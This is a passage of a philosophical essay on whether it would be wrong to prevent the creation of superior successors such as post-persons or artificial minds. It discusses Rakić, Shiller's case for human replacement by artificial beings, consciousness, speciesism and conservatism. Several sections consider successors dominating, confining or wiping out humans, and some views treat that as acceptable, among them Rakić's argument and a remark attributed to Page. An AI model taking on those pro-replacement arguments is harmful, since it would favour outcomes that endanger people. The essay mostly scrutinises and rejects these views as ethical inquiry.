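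Douglas's case is stronger if existing people would become the post-persons. A woman who remained the same individual after enhancement would gain a better life and more protection from sacrifice, so preventing her enhancement would deprive an existing person of those benefits. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he adds that enhancement might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse, since the enhanced would gain some. But the losses would fall on those who had become least protected, and Agar would reply that the gains don't make up for that. A ban on enhancing living people therefore has to be fair to both groups, even if the simple case for permitting prevention is accepted.

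### Bad masters and better judges

In *The perils of post-persons*, Robert Sparrow (2012) agrees with Agar that creating post-persons would be foolish, but thinks they are easier to imagine than Agar allows. If we base moral status on interests, then beings who lived for hundreds of centuries, or felt pleasures we can't conceive of, might have interests that set them above us. Buchanan's emphasis on reasoning may not protect us either. Small children can give some reasons, but adults don't treat them as full participants in argument. Beings with lifespans of 100,000 years might similarly decide that we can't sustain a thought long enough to count as reasoning.

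Sparrow is more worried about what post-persons would do to us than about what they would be entitled to do. Humans abuse animals on an enormous scale even though the animals' suffering matters, and we favor human infants over apes that have a better claim to be persons. He suspects that people partly define "the human" by whom they are allowed to mistreat. His worry remains even if Buchanan is right that no higher status exists. Successors who wrongly believed they were superior could be as dangerous as successors who were right. Victims of the mistaken group would at least have the right to complain, but that right would do little to protect them.

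Vojin Rakić's *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion from Agar. Rakić defines post-persons as beings who always do what they believe to be right, whereas we often don't. He admits that when tired he might take the last seat on a bus ahead of a pregnant woman. He argues that post-persons would probably spare us, because many people already hesitate to wipe out species of lower status, and morally better beings would hesitate more, especially since they would owe their existence to our choice.

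Rakić also argues that because post-persons make better moral judgments than we do, even their decision to annihilate us would be morally superior to our wish to go on living. He concludes that we have a duty to create them, since we are obliged to improve our moral judgments. He allows that we might delay or proceed gradually out of concern for our own survival, and he insists that moral enhancement be voluntary.

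Rakić's argument, unlike Douglas's, would make prevention wrong if it worked. But a being that always acts on its moral beliefs may have bad ones, as a consistent fanatic does. Even if post-persons also judge better than we do, they may not be right every time, just as the best doctor in a hospital may be wrong about some patients. The duty to improve our own judgment doesn't support Rakić's conclusion either. A magistrate who keeps making mistakes ought to study the law and listen more carefully, but she has no duty to produce a child who will be a better magistrate.

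Rakić thinks that if we refused to create post-persons, we would be failing to do what morality requires of us, but even he doesn't claim that they would be the victims. Douglas sees value in the lives they would have, but that doesn't mean we would wrong them by never creating them. A higher moral status would give a being's interests more weight, but a being that never exists has no interests.

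### Once successors exist

If a successor is created and is a person, it can want to go on living, and killing it would take away a future it has begun to plan. Our freedom not to create it doesn't give us the right to destroy it, just as a couple's freedom to stay childless doesn't give them the right to kill a baby.

Switching an artificial mind off and on again need not end its existence. A patient under anaesthetic wants nothing at that moment and wouldn't notice being killed, but a surgeon still may not kill him, because he has a life to wake up to. A paused conscious successor seems to be in the same position, with its memories and plans preserved in storage. Deleting a file that nobody has ever run is closer to not conceiving a child, unless the file is a copy of a mind that already has plans.

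A successor would also have a claim not to be locked up, but others could sometimes override it. Mary Mallon was a healthy cook in New York who carried typhoid and infected people she worked for. The city isolated her for a total of about 26 years. Historians still argue about whether this was fair, but few people deny that a city may sometimes isolate a dangerous carrier, even a blameless one. A successor that endangered everyone could be confined on similar grounds if nothing gentler would work. But New York hadn't created Mallon, whereas engineers who built a person they expected to have to imprison would be responsible for its predicament as well as for the danger.

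Sutton also objects to keeping superior minds subservient. At a 2023 University of Toronto conference, according to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's summary in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that some might be more like citizens than tools. He gave self-driving vehicles as an exception. He thought that humans and AI agents could live together peacefully without sharing all their goals, as people with different goals already do.

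Sutton is right that enslaving these systems would be wrong if they are persons, but intelligence alone doesn't make them persons. It is also hard to say whether we may design a mind to enjoy serving. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that this could be permissible, since the mind would be doing what it wanted. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think we should design any AI that deserves human-like moral consideration to have self-respect and the freedom to reject our values. Parents who raised a daughter to want only to do their housework would have treated her badly, even if she was cheerful. But she would have been the same person with a different upbringing, whereas a mind designed differently might have been someone else, so the non-identity problem arises again.

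None of this makes it wrong to refuse to create such minds. Slavery wrongs the slave, and successors who are never created can't be enslaved. Rifat reports that Sutton also warned against holding AI agents to an inferior status because they might eventually assert their place as our successors, but that danger also arises only if someone builds them.

Sutton's objection affects the choice indirectly. Many people hope to avoid the dispute by building superior minds and keeping them permanently under control. If those minds would be persons who wanted their freedom, that plan is unacceptable except where confinement is needed to protect others. So someone who accepts Sutton's view of slavery but does not share his confidence about living alongside free successors has a stronger reason to prevent their creation.

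## Whether a better future makes prevention wrong

An act can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular, as in the case of the woman who conceives while taking the medicine that causes migraines. Preventing the creation of successors might similarly be wrong because it might make the future much less happy than it could have been, even though no successor would exist to complain.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

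The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should let itself die out and leave the earth to artificial creatures with better lives. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally important feature that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the faults that afflict humans.
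3. If we can make later generations much happier without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and effort that support humans could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. So, once we can create such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and devote the earth's resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two steps. He thinks artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and admire a theorem. He also argues briefly that they could be conscious. If neurons control what we do, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then engineers can build creatures that act as we do, and it would be natural to think that they also feel as we do. We grow old, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether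 or not those traits made anyone happy. A designer would have no reason to copy these faults.

Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle, and defends it by comparing it with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which most people already accept. That principle holds that we should not improve our own lives in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us, even if our choice affects who will belong to those generations. For example, it seems wrong to get rich by burning coal that will badly overheat the world of 2150. The people living then may exist only because we burned the coal, since otherwise their ancestors would have led different lives and had different children, but that hardly excuses us.

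Someone might accept this and still deny that we must make the future better. Breaking a neighbour's leg is much worse than failing to buy him a holiday. Shiller answers that this distinction between harming and failing to benefit applies only if the same person exists either way. If our choice determines who will exist, burning coal doesn't make any particular person worse off. It produces a worse-off group of people instead of a better-off one, and choosing human descendants over artificial ones would do the same. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them, so the benefits must have some weight.

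This last point doesn't establish a duty. A policy's benefits might make up for its harms without obliging anyone to adopt it. Similarly, according to the procreation asymmetry, a child's expected happiness can make having the child permissible without making it obligatory.

We can also condemn burning the coal without accepting the Future Beneficence Principle. Perhaps each generation owes later ones the conditions for a decent life, whoever they turn out to be, just as a landlord owes any tenant a sound roof but not a swimming pool. On this view, we may not leave the people of 2150 with ruined harvests, but if human lives would be good then, we needn't ensure that other beings have splendid ones. But the view would also let us choose a much poorer future over a richer one for slightly cheaper petrol, so long as everyone in the poorer future had enough. Many people will find that hard to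 accept, which gives Shiller's principle some plausibility.

### How little Shiller demands

Shiller argues for a mild form of extinction, in which people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He rejects the use of force, doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide, and wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children. His principle applies only when the sacrifice for us is comparatively small, so he thinks it must be possible for humanity to end in relative comfort.

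He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", not that it is a duty, and he allows that if we declined we might have "done nothing wrong". Someone could accept his whole argument and still think prevention is permissible. A ban is harder to defend on his view, because he appeals to a right to decide what kind of children to have, and people who want artificial progeny could appeal to the same right.

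### Imperfection, improvement and variety

One objection to Shiller is that imperfections make our lives better, because a life in which we got everything we wanted might be pleasant but pointless. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are worth having. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and we don't behave as if it had. For example, parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will value solvency more later.

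This is a good reply, but designers would have to answer for every weakness they included, whereas nobody is to blame for the weaknesses that evolution gave us. Shiller says that designers could give artificial creatures gambling problems or neurotic insecurities if these improved the creatures' lives. But a father who deliberately gave his son a gambling problem would be doing something terrible, even if the son's eventual recovery made a fine story.

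Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller answers that our bodies were not made to be easy to repair, and that removing one fault may cause others. Even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources might support many more artificial creatures. But humans could also be improved less drastically. According to Daniel Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith regards AI as a set of tools that might help us think more clearly and become better philosophers. On that view, the successor worth wanting is a wiser civilisation. Humans might gain some of what Shiller hopes for without being replaced, although nobody knows how much.

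The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's variety, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural variety. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If variety required some humans, a token number in small communities would be enough. That would still count as coexistence, so coexistence might leave us with very little.

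The LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* gives a more appealing example, an engineered forest with glowing mushrooms, peaches, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. The writer wouldn't want it to replace every natural forest. That preference seems sensible, and it supports keeping humans even if successors would have better lives. It doesn't support preventing the creation of successors, since anyone who likes both kinds of forest has a reason to plant the new one.

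### A comparison in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the next generation could consist of ten billion humans, each with a well-being of 50, for a total of 500 billion. The same resources could instead support 40 billion successors at 90 each, for a total of 3,600 billion. The change would lower the well-being of each of the eight billion people now alive by 5 points, or 40 billion altogether, which leaves 3,560 billion. Humans and successors might also be able to share the earth, with humans keeping a quarter of the resources and nobody now alive losing anything.

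| Future | Next generation | Sum of well-being, less any cost to the living | Change for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion humans at 50 | 500 billion | 0 |
| Replacement | 40 billion successors at 90 | 3,560 billion | −40 billion |
| Coexistence | 2.5 billion humans at 50 and 30 billion successors at 90 | 2,825 billion | 0 |

Replacement is about seven times as good as a future with only humans on the total view, but worse on the person-affecting view. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist whichever choice we make. This excludes the ten billion future humans and the 40 billion successors, leaving only the people now alive, who lose 40 billion under replacement.

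Most of the advantage of replacement comes from there being four times as many successors as humans, since each successor is less than twice as well off as a human. On the total view, replacement would still be better if each successor had a well-being of only 14, because the sum would be 520 billion after subtracting the loss to the living. Shiller's thesis doesn't cover that case, since he requires the successors' lives to be significantly better. But anyone who relies on the total view has to accept that replacement would be better even then, and few successionists want humans to give way to a larger population of much less happy beings.

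The figures also depend on our being able to count successors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a system may run at once, but he isn't sure whether copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. If 40 billion machines formed a single mind with a well-being of 90, the total would be 90, not 3,600 billion. A mind that large might have a much higher well-being, but we would then need a way to measure it.

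Coexistence yields 79% of the replacement figure without making any living person worse off. A strict defender of the total view would still prefer replacement, but everyone else can see that the successors' happiness is a poor reason for humans to die out when most of it is possible without that. Coexistence also makes it harder to justify preventing the creation of successors, because people who objected to losing 5 points each would no longer lose them. They would have to argue instead that the successors couldn't be trusted to keep to their share, as Torres expects, or that nobody has a duty to create happy beings even when doing so makes no one worse off.

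### Successors who feel nothing

These totals depend on the successors being conscious. The fallback that Lavazza and Vilaça propose in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) does not obviously require consciousness. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, which a successor might preserve. In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler reads them as allowing that such a successor could be psychologically continuous with us without having any experiences.

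Erler thinks this idea is strange but not incoherent. On one well-known theory, a person survives if enough of her memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way. If a state counts as a belief because of what it does, such as guiding what someone says and does, an unconscious machine could have beliefs. A woman might then survive human extinction as a machine that remembered her wedding and felt nothing about it. Erler doesn't find these assumptions fully persuasive. Even if they are true, it is hard to see why she should care about surviving in this way.

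Erler concludes that we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if they were conscious. He therefore suggests treating Lavazza and Vilaça's argument as a case for developing conscious machines, which would require tests that could show whether a machine was conscious.

There is no generally accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them, though brain waves may not be essential. A machine's output is also weak evidence, because a system trained on people's descriptions of pain could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know, but he points out that this leaves the moral question open, because scientists might someday understand consciousness well enough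 to resolve this doubt.

If unconscious successors count for nothing, replacement has a higher expected total than a human future only if successors have more than a 15% chance of being conscious. At 15%, the expected value of their future is 540 billion (15% of 3,600 billion), which equals the 500 billion from the human future plus the 40 billion lost in replacement. At 50%, the expected total from replacement would be 1,760 billion, well above that of the human future. But there would be a 50% chance that humanity had died out and been replaced by machines that felt nothing.

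People could reasonably refuse that gamble, even though it has the higher expected value. Someone with one house may decline to bet it on a coin toss that could win four, and people can be at least as careful with everyone's future. Coexistence would be safer, because there would still be 2.5 billion humans if the successors felt nothing. On these figures, it also has the highest expected total when the probability that the successors are conscious is between about 14% and 18%. Another option is to wait until people understand consciousness better.

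Even if successors would be conscious, it would not follow that we should make way for them. The title of one episode of Faggella's podcast names Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, and includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees believes humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. But a family looking for a home is also conscious, and that doesn't oblige anyone to move out for them.

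### Goods we can't imagine

Shaun Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella defines a worthy successor as something that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella hopes for an intelligence that would populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions. Such beings might enjoy goods as far above ours as music is above an oyster's pleasures.

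It is reasonable to hope that more intelligent successors might be capable of goods that humans aren't. A six-year-old can't see what adults get out of a long conversation, but would be wrong to conclude that they get nothing. It would be surprising if human brains happened to be capable of every good there is.

However, it is hard to know that some good is higher than ours without experiencing it. John Stuart Mill proposed that the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who know both would prefer. Nobody alive can compare human pleasures with a successor's. An enhanced person who remembered her earlier life could, but a machine that had never been human might understand our pleasures no better than we understand its. Bostrom has written a letter from an imaginary posthuman who tells us that our best moments come nowhere near what he has now. Someone who had lived both lives would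 be a good witness, but because this posthuman is fictional, his letter is not testimony of that kind. The philosopher Jon Rueda (2022) considers the letter in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, as part of a reply to people who think that posthumans would require too great a sacrifice from their predecessors.

Faggella also makes moral value follow from capability, intelligence and survival, which is doubtful. Eric Schwitzgebel describes more plausible grounds in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. A being might matter more than we do if it had far greater pleasures, could reason far better about its duties, or could flourish more fully in activities such as friendship. None of these follows from being hard to destroy. Bacteria have survived for billions of years and will probably outlast us, but nobody argues that we should therefore give way to them.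 Faggella would need to explain why an intelligence that filled a galaxy would also have a life worth living.

Unimaginable goods also make the numerical comparison less reliable. If each successor's well-being were 900 instead of 90, the probability of consciousness needed to justify replacement would fall from 15% to 1.5%. At 90,000, it would be 0.015%. Someone could then recommend human extinction with almost no evidence that the successors would be conscious, by describing their lives as sufficiently wonderful. Pascal's argument that we should believe in God for the chance of an infinite reward also uses the size of a reward to outweigh its improbability, and most people rightly distrust it.

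### Choosing what we don't understand

Andrés Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, thinks that this kind of ignorance defeats the whole case for posthumanity. He argues that the only compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthuman lives were better, since calling the change inevitable or heroic gives nobody a reason to pursue it. He then asks, responding mainly to Bostrom's writings, what we would have to know to say that they were better.

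Vaccari argues that to choose something because it is good, we need reasons we can understand. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can sensibly agree to try it if she likes flying and hears that it is safe. But posthumanity would result from countless separate decisions by people with different values. Nobody could describe the outcome they were agreeing to, and Vaccari holds that unknowns can't be reasons.

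This is a strong objection to pursuing goods we can't imagine, but it is weaker against Shiller, who wants to avoid cancer, dementia and cruelty. We don't need to know everything about a life to know that it would be better without dementia. Parents vaccinate a baby without knowing what she will grow up to enjoy.

Rueda tries to extend the doubt to these familiar goods by arguing that posthumans might not value what we value, so a utopia we planned for them might not suit them. He cites Jonathan Glover, who advises against planning utopias for later generations because they are unlikely to share our values. A defender of Shiller can answer that designers could give successors values that fit the lives they would lead. This answer depends on Shiller's assumption that we could design minds as we chose, but his argument already needs that assumption.

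Vaccari also objects that people who care about human benefit should start with those in greatest need. He writes that 40,000 children die every day from starvation and easily preventable diseases. That figure is decades out of date. United Nations estimates put deaths of children under five from all causes at about 13,000 a day in 2023. His point is still a good one, because money for food and medicine would help children who are certainly conscious and suffering. A successionist may reply that we could feed the children first and create successors afterwards, so the objection supports at most a delay.

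Vaccari points out that people who oppose posthumans because the outcome would be dreadful are also making a forecast, so his doubts apply to them too. Our ignorance therefore doesn't show that we must prevent the creation of successors, though it does make it easier to argue that we may. Similarly, a doctor has no duty to give her patients an untested drug, even if it might be a miracle cure.

### Whether we must bring about the best outcome

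Even if we knew that a future with successors would be better, that would not make it wrong to prevent their creation unless we must always bring about the best outcome we can. Shiller doesn't claim that we must, so anyone who uses his argument to show that prevention is wrong has to add that premise.

Rueda shows how far the premise could lead. He starts from Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one with the best prospects. The principle doesn't require anyone to have children, but Rueda observes that most people want humanity to have descendants of some kind, and he applies it to the whole species. He calls the result the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards creating posthumans whose existence would be substantially more valuable than ours. A strict utilitarian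 doesn't care which species enjoys the well-being, so if humans stood in the way, human extinction would be a duty rather than a heroic act beyond duty.

Rueda himself rejects the principle. He thinks the change could divide society and lead to conflict between humans and posthumans. The generations who brought it about would make heavy sacrifices for beings who might never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. He adds that posthumans might also be dissatisfied and seek their own extinction for the sake of something better still. He concludes that bringing about our own extinction for posthumanity would at best be admirable, and that the programme is ethically flawed.

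The losses would not trouble a utilitarian much. In the example above, each living person would have to lose nearly 390 points in the transition, more than seven times the well-being of an average human life, before replacement became worse than a human future. Failure wouldn't matter much either if people could then carry on as before. Even counting the 40 billion they would have given up, a 2% chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt. Rueda's objections are much stronger if it matters who bears the losses, and most of us think it does.

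These sums are also a reason to doubt that we must always do what is best. If replacement took away all 50 points from everyone now alive, the total would still be 3,200 billion, more than six times the total for a human future. Shiller rules out force and insists on comfort for the last humans, but replacement could produce the larger total without either. In a footnote, he also calls it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on earth to make room for artificial creatures. People who find that appalling have a reason to question whether we have any duty to make room for better lives.

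There is a serious case for the premise, however. If we agree that one outcome is better than another, all things considered, it seems perverse to choose the worse one. In 1972 Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin their clothes, but it would plainly be wrong to walk on. We seem obliged to do a great deal of good when it requires very little sacrifice, and Shiller says something close to this about future generations. Shelly Kagan has argued that people who believe we may sometimes do less than the best have never satisfactorily explained why.

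The usual answer is that the premise demands too much. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons could do more good by buying mosquito nets for strangers. A strict maximiser would have him cancel the lessons and then give up nearly everything else he enjoys, until giving more would hurt him as much as it helped others. Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that each of us has a prerogative to give our own interests extra weight. If we may count our own interests ten times as much as a stranger's, a woman may refuse to lose 5 points of wellbeing to give a stranger 40, but not to give him 60.

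This prerogative may not be enough to excuse prevention. In the example, the living lose 40 billion if they are replaced, and the next generation's total rises by 3,100 billion. We would have to give our own interests nearly eighty times as much weight as theirs to be allowed to refuse. If failing to create successors were like leaving 40 billion strangers to drown, it would be monstrous to do so to avoid a small inconvenience.

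But the two cases differ, because the child in the pond already exists and will die if nobody helps. Suppose instead that a man could have a child through a surrogate who was happy to help. Having the child would lower his own well-being by 5 points, and the child would have a well-being of 50, or even 500. He may still decline, and he doesn't have to show that his 5 points matter more than the child's happiness. People are free not to create others, even when the gain would be far greater than the loss. A strict utilitarian denies this, and holds that whether prevention is wrong depends entirely on what successors would be like and what else might happen. On this view, prevention would be wrong if the gain in well-being from creating successors were large enough.

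The freedom not to create is hardest to defend when creating would require no sacrifice. If pressing a button would produce a billion happy beings on a distant planet who would never have any contact with us, someone who couldn't be bothered to press it would seem mean, and might even be acting wrongly. Creating successors would be a much more serious matter, because they would be more capable than we are and might live among us.

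Shiller could reply that we are like the woman deciding whether to wait until she has finished her medicine, not the man with the surrogate. There will be another generation in any case, and we are choosing who will belong to it. This is a better defense of his conclusion, and it doesn't require a duty to create anyone. However, people don't always think we must choose the better-off child. Suppose a couple could have a child of their own who would have a good life, or use a donated embryo that would probably become a healthier and happier child. It would not be wrong for them to have their own. The woman taking the medicine would have a child of her own either way and would only have to wait three months, whereas the couple would be giving up something that matters a great deal to them. Humans who prefer human descendants could make the same argument, provided that attachment to one's own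 kind is a good reason and not a prejudice.

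## Whether humans may favour their own survival

Larry Page seems to have thought that favouring one's own species was a prejudice. According to Elon Musk, Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for caring more about humans than about future digital beings. Astral Codex Ten quotes a news report that places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, where Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Musk repeated the story in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Eva Roytburg (2026) reports in Fortune's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that he credited OpenAI's existence to the insult. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived (quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). The story suited Musk, who wanted the jury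 to believe that he had helped found OpenAI to protect humanity, and Page may remember the conversation differently.

The word "speciesist" can also cover two different attitudes. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains it as caring more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI". That could describe someone who would let a conscious machine suffer to save himself a minute's work, which is bias against a being that exists. It could also describe someone who would rather nobody built the machine, but he has not yet given too little weight to any being's interests.

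### What Singer's argument implies

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The animal rights campaigner Richard Ryder coined the word, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* quotes Singer's definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias".

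In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1989) argues that the principle behind the movements for the liberation of black people and women extends to animals. People differ in intelligence and strength, but their claim to equality doesn't depend on these. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer writes that "Equality is a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact." The ideal is to give the same weight to the same interests, whoever has them. If a lack of intelligence doesn't make a human's pain matter less, it doesn't make a pig's pain matter less either. The only difference left is species, which Singer thinks is no more relevant than skin colour.

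This argument implies that if a successor could suffer, its suffering would matter as much as equal suffering in a human. But it also counts against successionists who think that more intelligent beings matter more. If lower intelligence is no reason for humans to discount a pig's pain, it is also no reason for a successor to discount human pain.

Equal consideration doesn't require anyone to create successors. A teacher who must give all her pupils equal attention has no duty to enrol more pupils. Singer treats the creation of new beings as a separate question. In *Practical Ethics* he compares the total view with what he calls the prior existence view, which closely resembles the person-affecting view. Someone who rejects speciesism can hold either view. Shiller and Persson suspect humanity's defenders of bias, but they need more than Singer's argument to show that refusing to create successors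 is wrong.

On Musk's account, Page was talking about an AI that wipes everyone out. About eight billion people have an interest in staying alive, and giving weight to that interest doesn't require speciesism.

### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could favour humans without apology. In his own summary of his lecture, on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, he says that those who call this a prejudice are trying to project human attitudes onto the universe. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends his argument.

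Williams starts from the claim that nothing matters to the universe. Humans therefore can't matter more than other creatures from a cosmic point of view, but they can matter more to us, and he thinks that is enough. Critics of speciesism usually say that some other property counts instead, such as sentience or rationality. Williams asks why they choose those properties. If it is because we care about them, we also care about being human. If it is because those properties are simply better, the critics must imagine that our best features are "being cheered on by the universe".

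This is a good reply to anyone who, like Verdon, thinks the universe favours intelligence, but it is less effective against Singer. Julian Savulescu answers that one can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order, and that seems right. A man with a kidney stone can know that his pain is bad without a theory of the universe, and the same pain would be just as bad in a dog. Williams may have shown that concern for the dog has no firmer foundation than concern for humanity, but he hasn't shown that we may ignore the dog's pain.

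Williams also attacks the idea that we should judge our conduct from the viewpoint of an impartial observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. He thinks such an observer would find the suffering unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. Grau replies that no sane being could bear that much suffering, however much joy came with it. But people can be impartial without feeling everything they weigh. A nurse who decides which casualties the surgeon should see first can rank their injuries fairly without sharing their pain.

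### The benevolent aliens

Williams's best-known example concerns aliens who are cleverer and morally better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. In one version they offer to remove the prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams suspects that critics of speciesism would have to collaborate with the aliens, because their wish to resist might be another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left for everyone else is "Which side are you on?", a line quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). He also warns that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

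Williams compares humans who resist the aliens to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to dominate or absorb it. Such people act out of loyalty, and he says loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have.

But resisting the aliens doesn't always require loyalty. In Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten, scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and seize the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans, and he defends that choice by appealing to the basic rights of life, liberty and property. He asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people was being racist. The Native American obviously wasn't, and he didn't need to think his people mattered more than the English. The same rights would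 protect the aliens if we attacked them.

Alexander's answer is better than Williams's for a massacre, but it doesn't cover a peaceful replacement. Suppose the aliens asked us to have no more children, promised us a comfortable old age, and planned to fill the earth with happier creatures after we had gone. They would kill no one, and we could still say no. Loyalty to humanity might be our main reason for refusing, so it matters whether it is a good one.

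### Whether the same reasoning excuses racism

A white supremacist can also say that he is loyal to his own kind, and that white people matter more to him. Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with appeals to ethnic loyalty. He points out that racists usually give further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, which turn out to be rationalisations. People who care about humans seldom offer further reasons, because for them "it's a human being" is already a reason.

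Savulescu replies that racists could drop the false claims and treat race as a reason in the same way. That wouldn't make their racism any better, so this difference can't be what makes loyalty to humans acceptable. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and admitted that the difference didn't prove his case.

A better defence is to judge loyalty by what people do out of it. Many parents in Wales send their children to schools that teach in Welsh, although the children could get by with English. They want a language they love to survive, and they harm nobody. In the 1980s, Welsh militants burned down English people's holiday cottages, which was wrong however much they loved Wales. Racists likewise harm others when they deny them jobs, votes or safety.

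Some racism, however, harms nobody directly. A man might refuse to have children with a black woman because he wants white descendants. He is entitled to refuse, but his reason is ugly. Skin colour makes no difference to what he could share with a child, and his preference probably rests on contempt or a false belief. A preference for human descendants need not be like that. Being human affects how we grow up, fall in love, age and grieve, and someone can want those things to continue without despising a mind that lacks them.

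Savulescu also thinks species membership is arbitrary. He imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being matters even though the biological classification doesn't, and that we would still regard the silicon people as human. If he is right, our loyalty might also extend to some successors. A machine that had grown up in a family, told jokes and cried at funerals might seem to be one of us. Williams's argument would then give us much less reason to refuse successors who would live as we do than those whose lives would be alien to ours.

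Page's insult doesn't settle the matter in any case. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Shelly Kagan's conclusion that someone can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced. A person who has listened to the arguments and still thinks species matters may be mistaken rather than prejudiced, so clearing Musk of prejudice wouldn't show that he was right.

### Keeping what already exists

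People who want humanity to survive needn't claim that it is better than what might replace it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that don't depend on how much value it contains. We can value it as the particular thing it is, as an art lover values one old painting and wouldn't swap it for a slightly better one. We can also value it because of its relation to us, as a widow values her husband's letters. Cohen adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

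Other philosophers have explained the bias differently. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces it to people's attachments to things in their lives, which are painful to break. On his account, we have a reason to keep an object that someone is attached to, even if its value is fairly neutral. Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which resembles the person-affecting view. On this view, destroying a cathedral is bad for the cathedral, but no cathedral is harmed if a finer one is never built.

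These explanations have different implications for peaceful replacement. If only attachment matters, there is reason to keep humanity only while somebody is attached to it. An advertising campaign that made everyone indifferent to human survival would remove that reason, which is hard to believe. If humanity is worth keeping as the particular thing it is, people who stopped caring about it would be making a mistake.

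A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear that the bias towards existing things can't be absolute. An artist may paint over one picture to make a better one, and a country may replace its constitution. Nor should we accept something just because it is given, as smallpox was. A successionist could say that our successors would be so much better than we are that they would outweigh any such bias. But few people would exchange their child for a much happier one, and humanity seems to us more like a child than a painting.

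Cohen's argument, when applied to humanity, counts mainly against replacement, as does the example of the engineered forest. If humans and successors could coexist, creating successors would destroy nothing that Cohen wants to keep, unless their presence changed human life beyond recognition. Once successors existed, they would be valuable too, and Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things would be a reason to keep them.

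### What the world would lose

Torres's distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct helps to show what would be bad about replacement. Nearly everyone agrees that the process of Going Extinct is bad if it brings suffering or early death. Torres adds that the last generations might suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters don't. They couldn't console each other, as people in trouble often do, by saying that it's not the end of the world. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the sole survivor of a plague is wretched with loneliness. Friendly successors might keep the last humans company, but they couldn't comfort someone who grieved because there would be no more human children.

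Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, so a voluntary and painless extinction wouldn't be bad, with or without successors. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about whether extinction would be wrong. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it did no involuntary harm to people now alive.

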